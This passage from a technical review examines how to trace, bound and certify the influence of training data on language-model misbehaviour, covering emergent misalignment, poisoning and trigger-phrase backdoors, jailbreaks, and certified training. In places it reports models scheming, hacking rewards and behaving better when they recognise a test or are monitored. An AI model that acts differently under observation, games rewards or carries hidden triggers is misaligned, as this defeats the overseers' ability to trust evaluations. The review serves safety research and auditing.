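Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (September 2026) reported the most thorough check of this kind in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers below 3 as misaligned. They trained 12 models with different seeds for each way of filtering the data, so run-to-run noise is a much smaller concern than in most of this research.

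| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to the classifier | about 47% |

The retraining shows that some set of 1,180 examples, a fifth of the data, accounts for at least about five points of misalignment, but other sets of that size might account for more. The last rows also show that harmful-looking examples are not always the influential ones. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier told the two apart almost perfectly and better than the influence scores did, yet filtering by influence scores worked better.

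The bad examples can substitute for one another, much as A and B can. Before fine-tuning, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Together the bad examples raised misalignment by about 40 percentage points, but removing a random fifth of them changed almost nothing. Training on only 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to reach the full rate. The rate was 60% with the most influential 5% and still 20% with the least influential 5%. A developer who deleted the worst-scoring examples and kept the rest would still have a misaligned model.

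The scores also depend on the model used to compute them. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave scores with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well. A developer who uses a small proxy model to find the responsible examples therefore can't assume that the same ones matter in the full-size model. Paulo and colleagues also note that their method can't reveal interactions between examples.

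An ordinary influence function estimates a training example's effect on one particular answer, and tends to find documents that share the answer's wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the example's effect on a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". They tested this on two models and four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty school mathematics, each mixed half and half with good examples. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model's evil from 0 to 100.

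Removing the top-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting, and the new scores worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture had an evil score near 1, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high. So even if training on the full dataset produces a harmless model, training on part of it may not.

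A much faster method, which measures only how strongly each example activates the trait direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds. It did best on real assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on all of them raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while fine-tuning on the 5% it rated safest raised the score to only 0.8 and did not reduce the ability to follow instructions. But it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples in the faulty mathematics, whose harm is far removed from the trait.

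### Different questions, different rankings

Li and colleagues show that two attribution methods can rank the same documents differently even when both are exact. An example's influence depends on which behaviour is measured, what is done to the example (such as removing it or slightly changing its weight), and how the model then trains. Changing any of these defines a different quantity.

They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single lowest point, so they could compute the influences rather than estimate them. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

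| Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Effect on the loss, or on the score of the correct class | 0.41 |
| Removing an example, or slightly increasing its weight | 0.98 |
| Removing an example, or greatly increasing its weight | 0.77 |
| One training step, or training to a new optimum | 0.04 |

In a small neural network, the ranking of training examples by the effect of removing them was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of increasing their weight, even when the increase was slight. An auditor who used one ranking and a developer who used the other could therefore blame different documents without either making a mistake.

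The choice of behaviour matters most for language models, because gradient-based methods need a smooth numerical measure to stand in for a disposition such as deceptiveness. In the backdoor experiment, TracIn found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.87 when it tracked the model's score for the wrong answer, and 0.48 when it tracked the loss on the whole response. Tracking the loss on the explanation alone gave 0.10, no better than random choice. In another experiment, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from other questions. Tracking the answer worked best for finding the wrong answers, and tracking the explanation worked best for finding the copied explanations.

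An auditor who reads that a document "had no influence" should ask what quantity was measured, what change was made to the data, and how the model was trained. A claim about what would have happened without the document should be checked against a model retrained without it, using the test named in the claim to measure behaviour.

### When the model produces its own later data

So far, removing an example has left the rest of the training data unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader rewards some of them, and the model trains on the graded answers. Removing an early answer changes the model, and therefore the later answers it generates and trains on.

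Suppose a model cheats on a task in its tenth training step and receives a reward. It then cheats more often, and the grader rewards hundreds of later attempts. If a researcher deletes the tenth step and replays the recorded later steps, the final rate of cheating falls by one percentage point, because the hundreds of later attempts are still in the record. If the model instead generates new data from the eleventh step onward, it may never rediscover the trick, and the rate falls by 30 points.

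*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that no amount of replaying can reveal the second effect in general. It constructs training environments that agree on the probability of every possible future and on the result of replaying each one, but differ in the effect of the early example. Replays show how the altered model would learn from each record, but not which record it would have produced. The two effects can have opposite signs. In a task with two options and two rounds, replay can indicate that giving less weight to an early experience would improve the final model when it would actually make the model worse, because the experience steered the next choice in a better direction.

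If the model influences its later data only through its own actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, unlimited records of unaltered runs with the same history up to the early example would identify the effect. The analyst can reweight the recorded futures and average over them. If the altered model would have taken a recorded action with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, that future counts half as much. The original model must also be able to produce any future that the altered model could, because otherwise that future is missing from the records. Over a long run the weights multiply, so a hundred actions that are each 10% less likely give a weight of about 0.00003. In practice, a few records may therefore dominate the estimate.

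Post-training with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed grader nearly meets Rege's condition. It doesn't meet the condition if the model's progress affects the choice of later prompts or the grader's own training in some unknown way. Rege also shows that the gap between replay and the true effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the model keeps trying all its options. Replay may therefore be adequate for short training with a low learning rate.

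Experiments suggest that attribution in reinforcement learning is difficult even when the cause is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (October 2026), Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, the model received extra reward for some answers containing QZXBT, but only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 points in three runs. Removing the same number of random answers had no effect in any run.

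The attribution scores picked out the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well as or better than the best attribution method in two of the three runs. The reward scheme made gradients larger in the steps with extra reward, so high scores mostly marked the steps in which the model learned anything.

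Telling individual answers apart was harder still. After Nautiyal adjusted for how fluent each answer was, the main method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where guessing gives 50%. When he generated new answers from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%, which chance could explain. Comparing the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with a target built from real answers that contained them gave a signal in all three runs. In a long answer these few tokens have little effect on the total gradient, so scoring parts of answers may work better than scoring whole ones.

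## Training methods that limit influence by construction

A few training methods put an upper bound on how much any small set of documents can change the result of training. The bound holds whatever the documents contain and however they interact, so the developer doesn't need a causal graph of the data. Attribution scores and retraining cannot provide such a bound. Some of these methods produce a certificate, a proof that no change to the training data within a stated size can alter a stated output.

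### Partition and vote

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced the simplest method in 2020. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each document is in only one shard, so adding or removing it can change only one model's vote. For this to hold, each document's shard must depend on that document alone. If the developer assigned documents to shards in rotation, one extra document at the start would move all the later ones to different shards.

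Let V1 be the number of votes for the winning output and V2 the number for the runner-up. At worst, a changed document moves its model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After k changes, the gap is still at least V1 − V2 − 2k, so the winner is certain to stay ahead if

V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose that 62 of 100 models choose one answer, 21 choose another and the other 17 choose other answers. The gap is 41, or 2 × 20 + 1, so the certificate covers k = 20. If an attacker changed one document in each of 20 shards, the vote could become 42 to 41. Changing a document in a 21st shard could make it 41 to 42. Replacing a document counts as two changes if the new one belongs in a different shard.

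The proof assumes that one document can make its model output anything. It therefore covers cases that attribution scores can miss, such as two documents that can substitute for each other or 20 that work only in combination. It also doesn't require clean data. If up to 20 documents are bad, the group of models gives the same answer it would have given without them.

That answer may still be harmful. If thousands of stories about lying machines are spread across all the shards, all 100 models may learn to lie. If they all give the same lie, it gets the strongest certificate possible with 100 models.

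The method also reduces the amount of data each model learns from. Even when the vote is unanimous, certifying an output against 250 poisoned documents requires 501 shards. That number of documents was enough to install a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If a developer split a pretraining corpus of 260 billion tokens into 501 shards, each model would learn from only about half a billion tokens.

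### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the fifth token doesn't hold if a few documents could have changed the second. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore has the models vote on every token and uses the weakest token's certificate for the whole passage. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster for some certificates but can split the vote among slightly different wordings.

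Stability means that k changes to the training data can't alter any token of the output. Many changes of wording are harmless, so a second guarantee, validity, means only that k changes can't produce a particular harmful output. For example, advice on cleaning a worktop can begin with "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

Ghitu and Wicker certify validity by calculating how many votes an attacker would have to move to make the harmful output win. In an invented example, 45 of 100 models choose one harmless opening, 44 choose another and three choose a harmful one. Changing a single document could replace one harmless opening with the other, so the output has no stability. But to make the harmful opening win, the attacker would have to take votes from both leading options, and would need 28 changes just to tie for first place with 31 votes.

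In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to choose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They treated every other valid tool call as harmful. The median certificate covered 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the dataset. This is close to the maximum for 500 shards, so the models must have voted almost unanimously in at least half the test cases. A certificate can protect a wrong choice as strongly as a right one, and the vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

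A certificate of this size is large enough to use with an ordinary audit. If an auditor who recognises every bad example checks 603 of the 50,000 examples at random and finds none, then by the rule of three the dataset contains at most 249 bad examples, with 95% confidence. The developer could then claim that bad examples did not determine any tool call that has a certificate for 249 examples.

The claim would cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so one document in the pretraining data could in principle change all 500 votes.

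Training the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor (GPU), but response time on a single GPU rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running all the models in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

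Longer answers are harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker also trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences between answers, using 20 shards. With basic voting, the certificates covered about the first six tokens on average against one changed example, and less than one token against nine. Certificates of validity, which rule out a given unsafe answer, held for 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and for eight or nine tokens against nine changed examples.

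They also tested an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a particular name or topic, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the 20 voting models. The certificates cover far less than 10% of the data, so this result is encouraging evidence about this attack but not a guarantee.

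To bound a disposition, a developer has to combine certificates for many answers. Suppose the voting models misbehave on five of 1,000 test prompts, and 900 of the good answers have certificates for k = 20. Changing any 20 documents could then affect at most the other 100 answers, so the misbehaviour rate on these prompts can't exceed 10%. The certificates don't cover the same prompts with a trigger phrase added, so the developer would have to count the votes again for those.

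### Tracking every model that training could reach

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) derive guarantees for a single model by tracking the range of values each parameter could have reached if someone had changed up to n documents.

Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and four documents have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 (invented numbers). The average gradient is 3, so an ordinary training step moves the parameter to 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.70. With any one document removed, the average would be between 2 and 3.67, and the parameter would end up between 4.63 and 4.80.

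If someone could instead replace a document, the new one might have a very large gradient, so the developer has to clip every gradient during training, for example to between −6 and 6. The average gradient then lies between 0 and 4.25, and the parameter between 4.575 and 5. At the next step, each document's gradient also becomes a range, because it depends on the parameter's value, so the uncertainty tends to grow as training continues.

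After the last step, the developer checks whether every combination of parameter values within the ranges gives the same prediction. If so, Sosnin and colleagues call the prediction certified stable, and also certified correct if it matches the known right answer. Stability alone is not evidence of safety, because a harmful prediction can also be stable.

Influence functions approximate the effect of removing particular documents, while this method gives a proven bound for any n documents. But the parameter ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation picks the worst documents separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same documents for all of them. A failed check therefore doesn't show that n documents could change the prediction. The proof also assumes fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings, so it covers one seed, not the average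 over seeds.

The models are tiny compared with language models. The most exact version, which solves an optimisation problem covering the whole training run, took 54 minutes for a model with 10 parameters and 128 training examples. Computing the simple ranges took two seconds, but they were more than 20 times as wide in total. With the simple ranges, Sosnin and colleagues handled small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. For larger image networks, they applied the method only to fine-tuning the final layers. Their closest experiment to a language model used a 100-neuron classifier that judged film reviews from representations produced by GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and the guarantee did not cover GPT-2's own training data.

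Wider and deeper networks generally gave weaker guarantees. In a test with mislabelled handwritten digits, the method took a few seconds. Partition and vote took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models, but it gave stronger guarantees throughout. The faster method may be more useful for certified unlearning, where a developer wants to show that removing a few people's data would leave a prediction unchanged.

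### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each example's influence, usually by clipping its gradient during training and adding random noise to the result. According to *FlashDP* (2025), handling every example's gradient separately takes so much memory and computing that the method is hard to use for pretraining large models.

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

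P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one example can change a probability, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. S could be an event unrelated to privacy, such as the trained model misbehaving in a randomly chosen test situation.

If two datasets differ in k examples, we can turn one into the other by changing one example at a time and applying the inequality at each step. With δ = 0, this gives the group bound:

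P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(B) ∈ S)

The next table shows how quickly the bound weakens when ε = 1 and training on B gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.1% (an invented figure).

| Examples changed | Largest factor | Highest possible misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 7 | 1,097 | no useful limit |

At seven examples, the formula gives an upper bound of 110% on the misbehaviour rate. Applying the formula to the chance of good behaviour instead lowers that bound to 99.9%, which is still too high to be useful. To keep the combined effect of 250 examples within a factor of 2.7, the developer would need ε = 0.004.

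The bound also limits how much removing an example can lower the misbehaviour rate. If the rate is 20% with ε = 1, removing any one example would leave it at 7.4% or more. The developer can therefore rule out that a single example caused all the misbehaviour, but not that it caused more than half.

These rates are averages over the models that the random procedure might produce, so the guarantee applies to the procedure and not to any single finished model. An average of 0.1% could mean that every model misbehaves 0.1% of the time, or that one model in a thousand always misbehaves and the rest never do. Testing one finished model shows only that model's rate. To use the bound, the developer has to train several models or assume that training runs give similar results.

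Like the other methods, differential privacy guarantees only that the result is close to what slightly different data would have produced. If 1% of the corpus teaches deception, changing a few examples may still leave a deceptive model.

### The largest language models trained this way

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It appears to have remained the largest in 2026. In January, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) called it the first 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch this way. In June, Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented it as proof that the method works at production scale. In September, *The Privacy-Hallucination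 Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used it to study private pretraining.

Developers can fine-tune larger models with differential privacy, as the September study did with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. But the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. In return, Google found no memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training samples.

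The formal guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a δ too small to matter here. Changing one sequence can therefore multiply a misbehaviour rate by at most about 7.4. A hypothetical rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.74% if one sequence changes, 5.5% if two change and 40% if three change. For four or more sequences, the guarantee gives no useful limit, though the training data contained 13 trillion tokens. These figures may be too pessimistic, because *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that tighter group bounds exist for this kind of training.

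According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the differentially private model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The same presumably applies to dispositions, so differential privacy could stop a model from picking up a habit from one strange document, but not from thousands of similar stories. A method that blocked learning from thousands of documents would also prevent the model from learning anything useful.

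### What counts as one unit

A guarantee against 20 changes means little unless the developer defines one change. VaultGemma's unit of change is a sequence, not a document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. A 3,000-token document would fill parts of at least three sequences, so seven copies would count as at least 21 units, and the group bound would be useless for that document.

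*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) lists several privacy units, including a single text, everything one user wrote, and everything from an organisation. The choice matters because one user can supply many thousands of training examples, as *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) points out. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* describes two ways to protect whole users. The developer can limit each user to k texts and apply the group bound, or average each user's gradients before clipping them. Averaging makes the user the unit, so the bound no longer worsens exponentially with the number of texts.

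The natural unit for a safety claim is often a source, such as a website, an author or a teacher model. Suppose the 100-shard certificate covers 20 changed documents, but one website supplied 30, all in different shards. The certificate then doesn't cover the removal of that website. If the developer instead puts each website's documents together in one shard and gets the same vote, the certificate covers 20 whole websites. Likewise, if all the text from a teacher model with a hidden trait is in one shard, the trait can affect only one of the 100 votes through that text. But a very large source makes the shards unequal. If one teacher wrote half the data, the other 99 shards share the remaining half.

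Sharding by source requires lineage records that show which documents came from the same place, but the developer still doesn't need to know how the documents interact. If the records are incomplete, the developer can group near-duplicates, although this may miss a teacher model's paraphrases because they may look unrelated. A certificate for 20 sources still covers a website that appears under several names, as long as its documents are in no more than 20 shards.

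*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that developers can't neatly divide language data among people, because one person's private information often appears in what others write, and whole communities can share a secret. Ideas are spread across authors in the same way. If a thousand authors retell the story of a scheming machine, a certificate that no 20 of them determined an output doesn't rule out the influence of the story itself, because removing the story would mean changing the work of all thousand.

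## From tested behaviour to behaviour in new situations

A certificate and a measured misbehaviour rate both cover only the prompts that the developer tested. A disposition covers a range of situations, and users will put a finished model into many that no test included. The developer therefore observes only part of the outcome of training, even if they know exactly what the training data contained.

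### The untested share

Suppose a developer's tests represent 90% of a model's use, and the model misbehaves in 1% of them (invented figures). If p is the misbehaviour rate in the other 10% of use, the overall rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × p

Since p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. This is the worst-case method again, so the interval is as wide as the untested share. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of the same form for AI agents. Its width is the probability of conditions that never occurred in testing. To guarantee an overall rate below 5%, the developer in the example would have to reduce the untested share to about 4%.

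The most direct way to do that is to draw the tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI by taking real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. They compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time.

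The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors occurred because the simulated tools did not work like the real ones. If the developer in the example allows for a fivefold error, the rate in the tested share could be as high as 5%, and the upper end of the interval rises from 10.9% to 14.5%. That allowance would still have been too small for calculator hacking.

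Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API or Codex, its coding product. A developer making a claim about all use would have to count these as untested.

### When a test score does not carry over

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from tests: enough tests, inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the test items. The interval from 0.9% to 10.9% depends on all three being met within the tested 90%.

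A model that recognises a test may violate the second requirement. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The paper also shows that an average score cannot reveal the resulting difference in behaviour. Suppose half the contexts in an evaluation look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that misbehaves in every test-like context and never in the others gets the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

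In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, but other evidence indicates that recognising a test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 25%, so a claim that it is below 10% is false. If the developer knows only the direction of the difference, the test rate still bounds the rate in use. It is an upper bound if the test provokes misbehaviour and a lower bound if the test suppresses it.

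Training can violate the third requirement. Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in their fictional dilemmas by training Claude Sonnet 4 on tens of millions of tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

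Suppose, for illustration, that dilemmas like those in the test make up a tenth of the ethical dilemmas a model meets. Lowering the rate from 22% to 1% in that tenth lowers the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points, and the test does not show how the model behaves in the rest. Before the training, the developer might reasonably have taken the test score as a rough guide to other dilemmas. Afterwards, that assumption is much harder to defend, because the training has changed how the score relates to behaviour in those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for this reason.

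They had more success with 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This matched the best improvement on the test and gave the best overall result in the audit, even though the conversations were not much like the test or the audit. But the audit also covers a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the 0% misaligned rate of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, applies to their current tests and is not a guarantee.

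### Predicting an agent from its causal model

The worst-case range includes every possible behaviour in an untested situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much of this range an observer can rule out by treating the model as an agent that pursues a goal.

They assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. Utility, written Y, lies between 0 and 1. The observer sees the agent's inputs, its decisions and the results, but not the internal model. An assumption called grounding links the internal model to what the observer sees. Under this assumption, the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. This may be reasonable for an agent that learned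 by trial and error in that environment.

Many internal models can fit the same observations but lead to different decisions in other environments. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision there.

Their first theorem covers a new environment that fixes some variable Z at the value z and changes nothing else. In the simplest case, Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent receives no other information before it decides. The observer can then rule out decision b exactly when some other decision a satisfies

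P(z and Y = 1 under a) > P(z and Y = 1 under b) + 1 − P(z under b)

All of these probabilities come from the original environment. The left side is the lowest expected utility a could have in the new environment, and the right side is the highest b could have. Cases in which Z had some other value don't show what would have happened at z, so the formula counts them all as failures for a and successes for b. If no decision a satisfies the inequality, at least two internal models fit the data, and b is best under one but not under another.

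In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients who had this blood pressure and did well | 20% | 40% |
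| Possible success rate with everyone at this blood pressure | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |
| Success rate in one possible internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate in another | 80% | 40% |

Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen. An AI with the first would keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch. The AI may believe treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

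If the decision doesn't affect Z, the formula can support a prediction of this kind only when the new condition, Z = z, held in more than half of the observed cases. This is because the left side can't exceed the share of cases with Z = z under a, and the right side can't be smaller than the share with Z ≠ z under b. For example, an auditor who has observed an agent without monitoring in only 5% of cases can't rule out any decision it might make when monitoring stops for good.

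The auditor would learn more from a separate set of tests without monitoring. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter when the agent is grounded in several environments. But the agent would also have to believe nobody was monitoring it, which brings back the problem of models that recognise tests.

The agent's decisions are even harder to predict after other changes to the environment. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data. If both know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, the observer can still infer something from the earlier data. In the paper's example, 90% of an older population has the level that 40% had before. Among patients at that level, the agent could believe treatment 1 is up to 55 points worse, compared with 40 points when the drug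 fixes everyone's blood pressure.

Weaker assumptions about the agent also widen the range. If its beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range again widens from 40 points to about 55. If its goal is related to the observed utility but not the same, the range depends on how closely the two are related. With no known relation, the observer can't rule out anything. This case worries safety researchers most, since an agent that deceives its developers may have a goal they don't know about.

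*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for assuming that an agent has an internal model. It proves that agents able to handle a wide range of tasks have a world model encoded in their behaviour. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The bounds also don't describe an AI model trained never to take certain actions, however useful they seem. Where the assumptions hold and the inequality rules out a harmful decision, the auditor can replace the 0 to 100% range for that situation with zero.

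### Identical data, different models

Training a second model on the same data can produce one that misbehaves in different situations from the first. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They took models from three training runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two models' failure rates on individual prompts.

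| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. If an auditor found that one filtered model and one unfiltered model failed on different prompts, the difference might have nothing to do with the filter.

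The data matters more for how often a model fails. It accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though these shares are rough. Even so, in 23.4% of comparisons between single models from two datasets, the model that failed more often came from the dataset with the lower six-model average failure rate.

Even a training recipe that specifies every seed produces a distribution of models, because the hardware adds its own variation, as it did in the partial retraining by Nadkarni and colleagues. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the new models resembled the original model only slightly more than models from a different seed did.

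In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average test scores were mostly stable, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers that became unstable during training and scored worse.

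To claim that a filter lowers misbehaviour, a developer must therefore compare the distribution of models that the recipe produces with the filter to the distribution it produces without it. Even if ten runs with the filter all produce acceptable models, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such runs would produce an unacceptable one. The developer can test the released model's behaviour directly, but the other runs matter when the developer says what caused that behaviour, or trains a replacement and relies on the old results.

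Chang and colleagues estimate that using one model's failure rate to estimate the average for models trained on the same dataset gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two single models is therefore about ±9.5 points. With three pretraining runs on each side, it falls to about ±5.5 points. These figures are only a rough benchmark for other tests because they come from small models and an automatic judge that missed many refusals.

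### Combining the two intervals

Suppose a filter's average effect on misbehaviour in tested situations lies between −14 and −2 percentage points, and the tests represent 90% of use (both invented). The effect in the other 10% could be anything from −100 points to +100. For all use together,

lower end = 0.90 × (−14) + 0.10 × (−100) = −22.6

upper end = 0.90 × (−2) + 0.10 × 100 = +8.2

The developer can guarantee that the filter helps in the tested situations, but not that it helps overall. The untested share adds twice its size to the width of the interval, because the behaviour of both the filtered and the unfiltered models is unknown there. To keep the whole interval below zero, the developer would have to reduce the untested share to less than 2%.

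Variation between runs adds further uncertainty, because the ends of the first interval are themselves estimates. With three runs per side, a margin of ±5.5 points would widen that interval to between −19.5 and +3.5, and the claim would then fail even for the tested situations. By the same benchmark, getting the margin below two points would take about 23 runs per side, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest. If the tests' share of use is also an estimate, its error has to be included too. Two intervals that each hold with 95% confidence are both correct with at least 90% confidence.

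The developer can instead treat the filter's effect in untested situations as a sensitivity parameter. Ignoring run-to-run error, the overall effect stays below zero as long as the filter raises misbehaviour in those situations by less than 18 points, since 0.90 × 2 = 0.10 × 18. Judging whether that limit is believable requires evidence from outside the original tests. The most useful evidence would be a separate audit of both the filtered and the unfiltered models in situations that neither the filter's designers nor the post-training team had seen.
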